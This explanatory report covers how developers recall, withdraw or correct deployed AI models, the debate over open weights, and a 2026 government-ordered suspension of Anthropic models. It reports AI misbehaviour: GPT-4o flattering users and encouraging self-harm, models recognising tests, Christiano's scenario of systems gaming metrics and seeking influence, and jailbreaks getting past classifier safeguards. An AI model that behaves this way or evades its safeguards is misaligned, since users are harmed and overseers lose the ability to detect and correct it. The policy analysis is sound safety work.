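# Recalling and correcting AI models after deployment

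## What it means to recall or correct a deployed AI model

AI developers release models before anyone knows everything the models can do, and some faults appear only once people are using them. Correcting a deployed model means restricting or changing it after release, and recalling it means taking it out of service. These terms come from older industries, where a manufacturer can ask for a car or a batch of medicine back. They fit AI models imperfectly because people can copy a model, and the company that built it sometimes can't control the copies.

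Testing before release does not remove the need for corrections. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argue in *Deployment corrections* that the range of possible uses is too wide to test in full, and that some dangers arise only when a model meets real attackers or connects to other systems. A model can also grow more capable after release, when users find better ways to prompt it or attach new tools to it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

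### Weights and copies

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model produces useful output, and after that they determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Many people have such a file at home without having asked for it, because Google's Chrome browser downloads a multi-gigabyte file named weights.bin to desktop computers by default. According to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), that file is Gemini Nano, a small Google model.

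Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. For large models, the computing power is harder to get. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 810 gigabytes of memory at its original precision and about half that at a lower precision. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of the chips for the lower-precision version at $200,000 or more, though people can also rent the hardware by the hour. Small models run on a personal computer.

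Using a model does not alter its weights, so to fix it, someone must replace the weights file or change the software around it. A chatbot, for example, consists of a model, an interface, and often filters that screen inputs and outputs. Developers train some safeguards, meaning any measures against harmful use or behaviour, into the weights and run others in the surrounding software. A person who runs a bare copy of the weights gets only the trained-in safeguards.

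The possible responses to a fault depend on where copies of the model are kept. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) without ever holding a copy. The operator can watch the traffic, slow it down, block an account or put a different model behind the same interface, sometimes without telling anyone. When a partner hosts the model, the developer has less direct control. Amazon's Bedrock service runs other companies' models inside Amazon's own cloud accounts, which those companies cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. A developer that wanted to stop its model there would have to go through Amazon.

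The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone may download, run and modify them. People often call these models "open source", but most developers don't release the training code and data. The developer does not know everyone who has a copy and cannot see what they do with it on their own machines. But many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them, and that company can change or stop the model for those users, just as the operator of a closed model can.

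In the remaining arrangement, installation, the developer supplies a copy for a particular device or a particular customer's servers. Developers keep much more control over some installed copies than others. Gemini Nano is stored on the user's disk, but Google can still replace it because Chrome checks for a newer version each time the browser starts, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*.

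A developer may have no control over a copy of its model on a customer's servers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an example. Early in 2026 the US Department of War labelled Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk, partly on the ground that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it hands the model to the department or a contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down that copy, or see what users type into it. It also cannot patch the model as the maker of ordinary software would. It has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it for use. Anthropic's contract banned certain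 uses, but the company had no technical means to enforce the ban. The department, however, could stop using the model, and in March 2026 its chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The court blocked the campaign against the company later that month.

| Form of deployment | Who holds a copy | Who can change it or switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | The developer | The developer, for all users at once |
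| Hosted by a cloud partner | The developer and the partner | The partner; the developer only through the partner |
| Published as open weights | Anyone who has downloaded it | Each holder, for that holder's copy |
| Installed on a device with automatic updates | The developer and every device owner | The developer, when the device next checks for updates |
| Installed on a customer's own servers | The developer and the customer | The customer |

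### Withdrawal, recall, rollback and repair

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawal aims to "prevent an AI system in the supply chain being made available on the market". Recall applies to systems already made available to deployers, the Act's word for organisations and people who use AI for anything other than private purposes. It aims to return the system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. This legal meaning is stricter than common usage, in which "recall" can mean almost any retreat from a release. The EU amended Article 3 in 2026 but left both definitions unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

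Under this wording, a measure counts as a recall because of its aim, so one that retrieves only one copy in ten is still legally a recall. Both definitions cover AI systems, the finished products, although the problem may lie in the model inside them. Elsewhere in the Act, the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall "the model", but Article 3 has no separate definition for that case. The idea of return also fits AI models poorly, because a customer who sends back a file, unlike one who sends back a car, may well still have it.

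Withdrawing a model means stopping further supply without touching the copies already in use, while recalling it means taking a model already in use out of service, by return, disabling or shutdown. For a hosted model the two are nearly the same, because the developer supplies the model anew with each answer and everyone's use ends when the servers stop responding. They differ only if the developer closes the model to new customers but lets existing ones keep using it. For an open-weight model, deleting the file from a download site is a withdrawal, but a recall would require every holder to delete their copy or stop running it.

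Both measures take something away from users, whereas rollback and repair leave them with a working model. In a rollback, the developer replaces a faulty version with an earlier one, which helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. O'Brien and colleagues consider the case where a developer cannot tell whether it does, and has to withdraw older versions along with the current one. In a repair, the developer fixes the fault and keeps the model in service, either by adding a filter around it or by training it further and swapping in the new weights. O'Brien and colleagues also point out a known weakness of repair by training. The usual method, rewarding a model for answers that people prefer, steers it away from dangerous outputs without directly removing its ability to produce them.

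### Five classes of deployment correction

A developer that finds a fault rarely has to choose between doing nothing and switching the model off. "Deployment correction" is the term O'Brien and colleagues use for the whole range of steps, from blocking one user to full shutdown, and they sort these steps into five classes:

- Limits on users: the developer blocks an account with a history of misuse, or cuts off everybody except an approved list.
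- Limits on frequency of access: it caps the number of prompts a user can send in an hour.
- Limits on capabilities: it filters out answers that contain, say, the genome sequence of a virus.
- Limits on uses: it forbids customers to build the model into self-driving cars, and bans those who do so anyway.
- Shutdown: it takes the model off the market, cuts the power to the machines that run it, or destroys the model outright.

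Developers can combine these, as one of the paper's hypothetical cases shows. A company raises the hourly limit on prompts, and users discover that the model can now work as an autonomous agent for long stretches. Some of them use these agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company keeps the model online but restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. It raises the limit again some months later, after identifying the culprits and introducing closer tracking.

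Companies have shut down deployed AI models before. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its abusive output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it produced made-up information. These shutdowns were easy because hardly anyone relied on either model. Dependence, meaning the cost and disruption to users when a model is withdrawn, was therefore low. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to act once other businesses have built products on a model.

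The paper limits its scheme to models that people reach through an interface, where the developer or another upstream party still controls access. The scheme does not cover open-weight models (the paper says "open-source"), for which these restrictions are "largely unenforceable". A developer can write a use limit into the licence of a published model, but it cannot close a user's account or slow their traffic. By the same test, the scheme also excludes a copy that runs on a customer's own servers, unless the customer or its contractor agrees to apply the correction.

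### Reach

A correction's reach is the share of a model's actual use that it changes. Even a correction that works perfectly wherever it applies may reach only part of that use.

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and also runs the model in its own app. The app accounts for 60% of use, and copies that people have downloaded account for the other 40%. The company learns that the model gives the wrong dose for a common medicine and corrects the version in the app. The reach of this correction is 60%, because the downloaded copies still give the wrong dose.

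Reach is the share of use that a correction covers, which can be quite different from the share of harm it prevents. The wrong dose is an accident that affects users more or less at random, so a correction with a reach of 60% prevents roughly 60% of the errors. Deliberate misuse is less evenly spread. If people send the model 1,000 harmful requests a day, and 900 of them go to downloaded copies because nobody is watching there, the same correction can stop at most 100 requests, or 10%.

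The reach of a correction also changes with time. An update to Gemini Nano does not reach a computer until Chrome restarts, so its reach grows as people restart their browsers. Updates to hosted models can miss some customers because some developers let them stay on a fixed version when newer ones appear, a practice known as version pinning. Fixing the original model does not by itself fix derived models, which other people have made from it by further training, compression or merging, or by training on its outputs. If a model's weights are public, nobody can state the exact reach of a correction, because nobody can track what happens on private machines.

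### What a correction needs

Someone first has to notice the fault. The operator of a hosted model can inspect its traffic, though O'Brien and colleagues warn that there may be too much to analyse well and that skilled attackers can evade monitoring. Anthropic cannot see what the Department of War asks Claude, so it relies on what the department reports.

Someone then has to decide to act, and the company best placed to decide usually has the most to lose. It loses revenue and reputation if it pulls the model, while a competitor whose model has a similar fault may keep selling. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers settle in advance who has the authority to order a correction and which events should trigger one. They also want some corrections to start automatically, because an automated system can fail before people have time to meet and decide.

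The action must also be technically possible, which control of the servers does not guarantee. In another of the paper's hypothetical cases, attackers bypass a hosted model's filters faster than the company can fix them, so its only remaining correction is to remove the model for everyone.

Finally, the correction has to reach the copies in use. Even if the developer of an open-weight model finds a flaw, decides to correct it, and publishes a sound replacement within a week, it cannot guarantee that users will adopt the update, as Bengio and colleagues note. Those who do not can keep running the flawed version.

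## The main views on whether a release can be undone

Almost everyone who argues about open-weight models accepts that a developer cannot get published weights back. In July 2026 a large group of companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending such models. Even this letter concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, puts the number of signatories at 235, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI.

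People draw different conclusions from the fact that published weights can't be recalled. Some think a developer has to settle everything before it publishes them. Others want developers to keep the weights private, offer the model through an interface and correct it as problems appear. Defenders of open weights reply that irreversibility justifies blocking a model only if it adds a serious danger beyond what people can already do. Some writers doubt that a developer could use even a working off switch once enough people rely on the model. Several of the people discussed below hold more than one of these views.

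### Publishing weights is final

Open-weight models come with "no undo button", according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) in *Beyond the Binary*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 an update to the hosted model GPT-4o turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which gets more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. If that model has a similar fault, OpenAI can publish a better one and ask people to switch, but it can't replace the copies they have already downloaded.

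A developer that publishes a model gives up the controls it would have as a host, from limiting requests to discontinuing the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list these controls and point out that the developer loses them for each copy as soon as someone downloads it. The developer can still ship filters with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial for anyone with a copy to switch off. A licence does not help much either. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's terms forbid military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway.

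The loss extends to versions that other people make from the original file. After a developer tests a model, finds it safe enough and publishes it, other people can train it further, strip out its safeguards, merge it with other models or connect it to tools that let it act on its own. They can then upload the results for others to modify again. There is no mechanism for testing these versions before people use them. Toh and Jain conclude that a good test result for the original is a poor guide to the safety of its modified versions, some of which would have failed the same test. Attackers can make similar changes to a hosted model if its developer lets customers train it further, but that developer can notice the attack and cut off the account. In research cited by Özcan and colleagues, even well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it, and standard tests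 often missed the change.

If publication is final, the tests before it have to be very good, and the people who stress finality do not think they are. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately well-funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hosts that model, so it can keep monitoring it while some doubt remains, whereas a developer that publishes weights has to resolve the doubt before release or accept it permanently.

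Zhang's remedy is to state in advance which attackers a test is meant to cover. The proposal describes an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This makes test results easier to interpret. If a company reports that novices made no progress with its model in a weekend, that is reassuring about similar attackers, but it doesn't show what a funded team could do in a year.

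Another way to handle an irreversible release is to delay making the weights public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) singles out two choices as especially important because release is irrevocable: the release channel and the accompanying documentation. In a staged release, the developer gives access first to auditors or selected researchers, then to larger groups, and watches what happens at each step. Bengio and colleagues describe this as one option for developers, which can reveal faults before a model is widely available. The developer can stop at any point before the weights go to the general public, although an early recipient could leak them.

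These arguments still allow for some open weights. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, with stronger evidence required for more capable models. Toh and Jain would sort systems into three tiers. Models for learning would have open weights and deliberately limited abilities. Models for research and business would require registration and monitoring, with stricter requirements for more capable models. The most powerful models would stay on servers whose operators know who is using them and can cut off anyone's access. Toh and Jain accept that the benefits of openness outweigh the risks for weak models, because even a version without safeguards can do only limited harm.

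Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models and would gain from restrictions on open ones, holds a similar view. In a July 2026 statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that released weights cannot be withdrawn. The statement also said that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that forbidding American companies to use Chinese ones would do nothing to stop criminals. Amodei instead proposed mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, and said this would work only if China took part.

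This position is hard to put into practice because it requires wide participation. One careful developer achieves little if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model, and Özcan and colleagues observe that this can easily happen because companies share no standard for deciding what is too dangerous to publish. They also reject waiting for a disaster before acting. Nobody has yet seen large-scale catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model, but without better testing, we may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after people have downloaded it.

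### Keeping control and correcting the model in use

O'Brien and colleagues start from the same weakness of testing but conclude that, if tests will always miss some dangers, developers should release models in a form they can still change. Their first recommendation is that developers keep control of access and take particular care where a business partner holds a copy of the weights. They wrote shortly after a US Senate hearing at which Amodei, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed the need for ways to recall dangerous AI models from the market.

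The idea has good precedents in nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts, which all have emergency shutdowns because their designers expect some failures to get past every precaution. O'Brien and colleagues adapt to AI a procedure that cybersecurity teams use for intrusions. The developer first works out what might go wrong and arranges fallback systems for customers who could not cope with an interruption. It then monitors the model's use, along with outside sources such as journalists' reports. When something goes wrong, it applies the correction, moves critical customers to their fallbacks and informs the authorities. Afterwards it repairs the model, tests the repair, restores service and looks for the cause. Contracts should warn customers from the start that the developer may take these steps.

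OpenAI makes a more ambitious claim, that releasing models is itself a way of making them safe. It calls this approach iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* says that OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that transform the world. If such a jump is coming, it makes sense to practice for it by treating each current system with more caution than its abilities seem to deserve. OpenAI cites its 2019 decision not to release the language model GPT-2 at first as an example. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If each one resembles the last, then watching people use the current model is the best way to learn how to make later ones safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

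The view that publication is final implies that delaying a release denies users some benefits but makes the world no less safe. OpenAI's view implies that delay also reduces safety, because developers go on to build stronger models without knowing how the weaker ones fail in real use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) restates the company's argument in discussing a model that works by itself for long periods. OpenAI had let some of its own staff use the model under supervision, and the model misbehaved in ways that none of the tests had covered. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI sees this as confirming that no fixed set of tests can cover everything that might go wrong, and that testing must therefore be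 combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

The argument works only if each new model is a small step beyond the last. A developer can learn from a mistake only if the mistake is survivable, and if a new model were far more capable than its predecessor, the first serious failure might also be the worst. OpenAI expects that some future models may be too risky for general release, and suggests offering them only to trusted users, or releasing tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. It treats publishing weights as a separate case, in which the developer should consider how a malicious person could modify the model. The leading argument for learning by release therefore supports only releases that the developer can revoke.

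Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its own history almost as soon as its post appeared (Fortune, 2025). He argued that the post shifts the burden of proof, so that OpenAI would release a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The ability to correct a model later makes such a shift tempting, because a company that is confident it can shut a model down may be less strict about what it releases.

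Control also depends on keeping the weights secret. Bengio and colleagues warn that a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model, just as anyone can from a published one, and that the stolen model would probably be more capable than published ones. They knew of no confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-equipped attackers. Even a company that guards its own model perfectly can be harmed by another company's leak. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, attackers repeatedly defeat a hosted model's filters with help from a rival's leaked model.

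### Irreversibility alone does not justify blocking a release

Defenders of open weights usually agree that a release can't be undone, but they deny that this is enough reason to forbid it. Many other things are irreversible, they argue, including publishing a chemistry textbook, and nobody thinks they should be forbidden for that reason alone.

The academic version of this argument dates from 2023 and 2024. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) lists the inability to rescind access as one of several distinctive properties of open models. Others are weaker monitoring and users' ability to run and adapt the models on their own machines. These properties bring benefits as well as risks. More people get a say in how AI behaves, the market is less concentrated, and scientists can examine the models directly. Kapoor and Bommasani propose judging the risks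 of open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what closed models and older technologies, such as search engines, already create.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, built its 2024 report on open weights around this concept and gave it an exact form. A risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater for powerful general-purpose models with published weights than for comparable models without them.
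- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, and from AI models too small to fall under the report's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights).
- It comes from models that developers have yet to publish, over and above the models already public.

Suppose a new model explains how to make a certain poison. If the popular closed chatbots explain it just as readily, the risk fails the first condition. If the recipe is in any university library, it fails the second. If a model that anyone could download last year gives the same answer, it fails the third, because the old model would remain available even if the new one were blocked. Publishing the new model has been shown to make matters worse only if the risk meets all three conditions.

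By this standard the evidence looked thin. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) called it "quite limited" and warned that proposals such as licensing, or liability for harm others do with a model, would burden open developers most. *Position* (Kapoor, 2024), the conference version of the same work on societal impact, found too little research to say how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks, bioweapons and several other kinds of misuse. Earlier studies had disagreed partly because they examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions. The NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open models and to act if that changed.

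The NTIA added two warnings that people who quote its conclusion tend to leave out. The first is that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another. The second is that researchers mostly study models that are already released, so proof that a model was too dangerous to publish might arrive only after its publication. The NTIA's position on this second point is close to that of Özcan and colleagues.

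Bengio and colleagues also point out that small marginal risks add up. Suppose a government blocks only models that raise the chance of some disaster by at least 10% over the models already available. If ten releases in a row each raise it by 7%, all of them pass, but the chance nearly doubles (1.07^10 ≈ 1.97). The NTIA's third condition is vulnerable to this problem because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

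Bommasani and colleagues held that some measures work better at choke points downstream of the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference lies in who receives the email and what it links to. An email provider's filter can check both, whichever model wrote the message, and even if none did. Companies that make DNA to order can likewise check each order for dangerous sequences. These defences work even when a model cannot be recalled. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that trying to confine AI to a few trusted companies makes society more brittle, because everything then depends on those companies' defences.

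The most developed recent statement is *Responsibility follows control* by Dries Buytaert (2026), the founder of Drupal, an open-source system for running websites. Buytaert argues that open weights divide control among several parties but do not eliminate it. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A repository such as Hugging Face controls which files it distributes and what it tells people about their origin. The company that builds a product on the model decides which data and tools the model can reach, which of its actions need a person's approval, and whether to keep a record of what it does. Users control whether they misuse the model. He thinks each party should answer for what it controls, and compares this to road safety, where carmakers certify their cars, drivers need licences, and a bar can lose its own licence for serving drunk customers.

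On this account, blocking a release is an exceptional step, justified only where safeguards in products and rules for their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. A government would need clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people already have?
- Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce that danger, and not merely shift access to another country or another distribution channel?

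Buytaert uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes fraud and ordinary product failures. A model could make a biological attack much easier and still pass the test if a foreign company were about to publish an equivalent model. Buytaert nevertheless calls irreversibility the best argument on the other side, and accepts that the release of a truly dangerous model could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous, but thought there would eventually be one.

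Some defenders of open weights see irreversibility as an advantage rather than a cost, because a developer that cannot take a model back cannot be pressured into doing so. This argument became stronger in June 2026, when Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a directive from the US government. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, calls the episode a wake-up call for Europe and proposes more open and autonomous European technology. Melious' *The Fable 5 shutdown and who holds the off-switch* says more bluntly that no foreign government can centrally switch off open weights once they are running on European servers. Melious sells access to open-weight models on such servers, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but it admits that export rules can still affect weights at the source and that its models are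 not the most capable.

Open weights also let people make repairs without waiting for the developer. The Microsoft letter argues that many teams can find and fix flaws in an open model, while a closed model may fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. It points to open-source software, which supports most of the internet. A hospital that finds a fault in a hosted model can only report it and hope the developer fixes it. If the hospital has the weights and capable engineers, it can retrain the model itself that week and keep the version it trusts for as long as it likes.

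Amodei agrees with much of the letter but disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic's statement gives an example from biology, in which a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with common materials, whereas a defence would take years to produce and distribute. Email filters can block fraudulent messages quickly and in large numbers, but there is no comparable defence against a new pandemic.

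### Dependence can take away the option to withdraw

All the arguments so far assume that a developer with the technical means to shut down a model could do so in practice. Scholars in an older tradition of technology research doubt this.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, society can change it easily but does not know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the harmful effects are plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is expensive and slow. Collingridge's example is the car. In the first decade of the 20th century, a British royal commission thought the car's worst danger was the dust it threw up from untarred roads, which was a reasonable judgement given what the commission could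 observe. Several decades later the other effects were obvious, but by then people had built their suburbs, shops and working lives around driving.

Collingridge describes an obstacle unrelated to copies, which he calls entrenchment. Other things adjust to a technology until nobody can remove it without also changing them. No technical barrier prevents a country from taking its cars off the road tomorrow, for example, but it would also have to change everything that has adjusted to them. He thinks better forecasting would not solve the problem, because nobody can foresee the important effects. He advises decision-makers to favour options that remain easy to reverse, and to keep alternatives available even when one option looks best.

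Applied to AI, this is a challenge to people who want developers to release models and correct them later. The longer a model is in use, the more its developer learns about its faults, but the harder it becomes to act on them. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and expect it to grow as more people adopt models and use them for more sensitive tasks. They think that customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators will press companies not to intervene, and that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cause deaths. This is largely why they propose so many partial corrections and insist on fallbacks. A company may be willing to slow a model down or restrict one of its abilities when it would not be willing to switch the model off.

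Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, explained how people might fail even to recognize a problem with the AI systems they had deployed. *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a world that gives more and more decisions to AI systems trained to achieve measurable results. These results differ from what people want. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime without reducing crime, and a company can report profits without creating much of value. At first the systems do well by both standards, and people grow richer. The gap gradually widens, but the systems are good at improving the figures that would reveal it. Experts argue about whether things are going well, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. The essay also has a more violent ending, in which some systems have come to seek influence for its own sake and a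 crisis such as a war or a large cyberattack sets off a chain of failures. By then people depend on the systems too much to remove them safely.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, adds a political mechanism. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in armies, and companies need people as workers and customers. This gives ordinary people leverage beyond their votes and is part of why institutions serve them. If AI does the work, institutions lose much of that reason. This can happen without any system rebelling or deceiving anyone, because each handover makes sense to the manager or official who decides on it when competitors are doing the same. Losing influence in one area also weakens people in others, for example when companies that employ hardly anyone shape the laws. People might eventually want to withdraw the AI systems but find that the institutions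 able to do so no longer answer to them.

Of these accounts, only Collingridge's describes what has already happened many times with other technologies. Christiano and Kulveit's group describe systems far more deeply embedded than any that existed when they wrote. They also give a reason to think that entrenchment could be worse with AI than with cars. Unlike cars or roads, AI systems could improve the statistics by which people judge them and do the work of the officials who might order them shut down.

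Open weights only partly protect users from dependence on a model. They free a user from relying on one provider, which is what the French council and Melious care about. But a hospital that runs its own copy of a faulty model, and has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, depends on the model as much as it would on a hosted one. It can legally and technically switch the model off, but it has no replacement.

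### The facts in dispute

This disagreement is partly about values, such as how much danger to accept for the sake of competition or national independence, but much of it depends on facts that people can investigate.

Published weight files are out of reach, but most users need someone else's help to find a model and run it. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a ban on dangerous open models could work because even criminals would generally have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. He compares such a ban to gun control, which improves public safety even though some criminals keep their guns. The NTIA likewise expected legal measures to work better against large models, which tend to run in commercial data centres. However,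 Bengio and colleagues observe that removing a model from the main platforms deters casual wrongdoers but not determined ones. The effectiveness of these measures therefore depends heavily on how much use, especially dangerous use, passes through platforms and data centres that can be shut down, and on whether those are in countries that would cooperate.

Views also differ on whether a developer can build protection into the weights themselves. If a model lacks a dangerous ability and an attacker would need great effort to add it, publishing the model is much less risky. Casper and colleagues think that anyone can undo any safeguard with enough further training, so a developer can at most make doing so burdensome. Amodei is somewhat more hopeful and points to recent research on training a model in separate modules.

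The case for developers keeping control depends on companies noticing faults in time, acting on them even at their own expense, and getting corrections to the products and derived models that others have built. Distributing corrections is a harder problem for defenders of open weights, because a fix by one of the many teams working on a model helps only the people who hear of it and install it.

Finally, the views differ on how quickly users come to depend on a model. If users can move to another model within a few days, Collingridge's dilemma matters little for any single model, and a developer can still withdraw a model if it finds faults late. But users who can switch models easily may still be unable to do without AI. A bank, for example, may be able to replace one provider with another overnight but be unable to return the work to people. In that case, if all the leading models shared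 a fault, nobody could withdraw them.

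## Switching off a model the developer still runs

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from all users within hours. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same evening that it received an order from the US government. OpenAI made a milder correction in April 2025, when it rolled back an update to GPT-4o. Control of the servers did not settle whether a model should be withdrawn or an update released, however. Anthropic never agreed that the fault justified a shutdown, and its models stayed offline for 18 days. OpenAI had released its update despite doubts among its own testers.

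### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for the general public, so it added classifiers to the public version, Fable 5. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. When one flags an exchange that might help with a cyberattack, it blocks Fable 5, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

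Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and nobody found a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

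Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 after its release. Its researchers found a way to make the model identify weaknesses in software, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding during a White House call about something else, and officials urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

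On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them online, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who used export-control powers to require a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

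The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. The shutdown therefore reached more users than the government had asked for, whereas the usual worry about a correction is that it will reach too few. The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the episode as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

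Willison (2026) recorded the time of the shutdown almost to the minute. The blog post, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, borrows its title from Anthropic's announcement and includes the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The model replied until just before 9:58 p.m. At 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8. The shutdown also affected people who used the model through other companies. Vercel, a reseller, announced in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it had cut off access for all its users.

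Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services the next day. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds got it back a little later.

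### Whether the fault justified a shutdown

The government gave several reasons for its order. Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the reported jailbreak had alarmed the administration, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Officials also claimed that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, as Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports.

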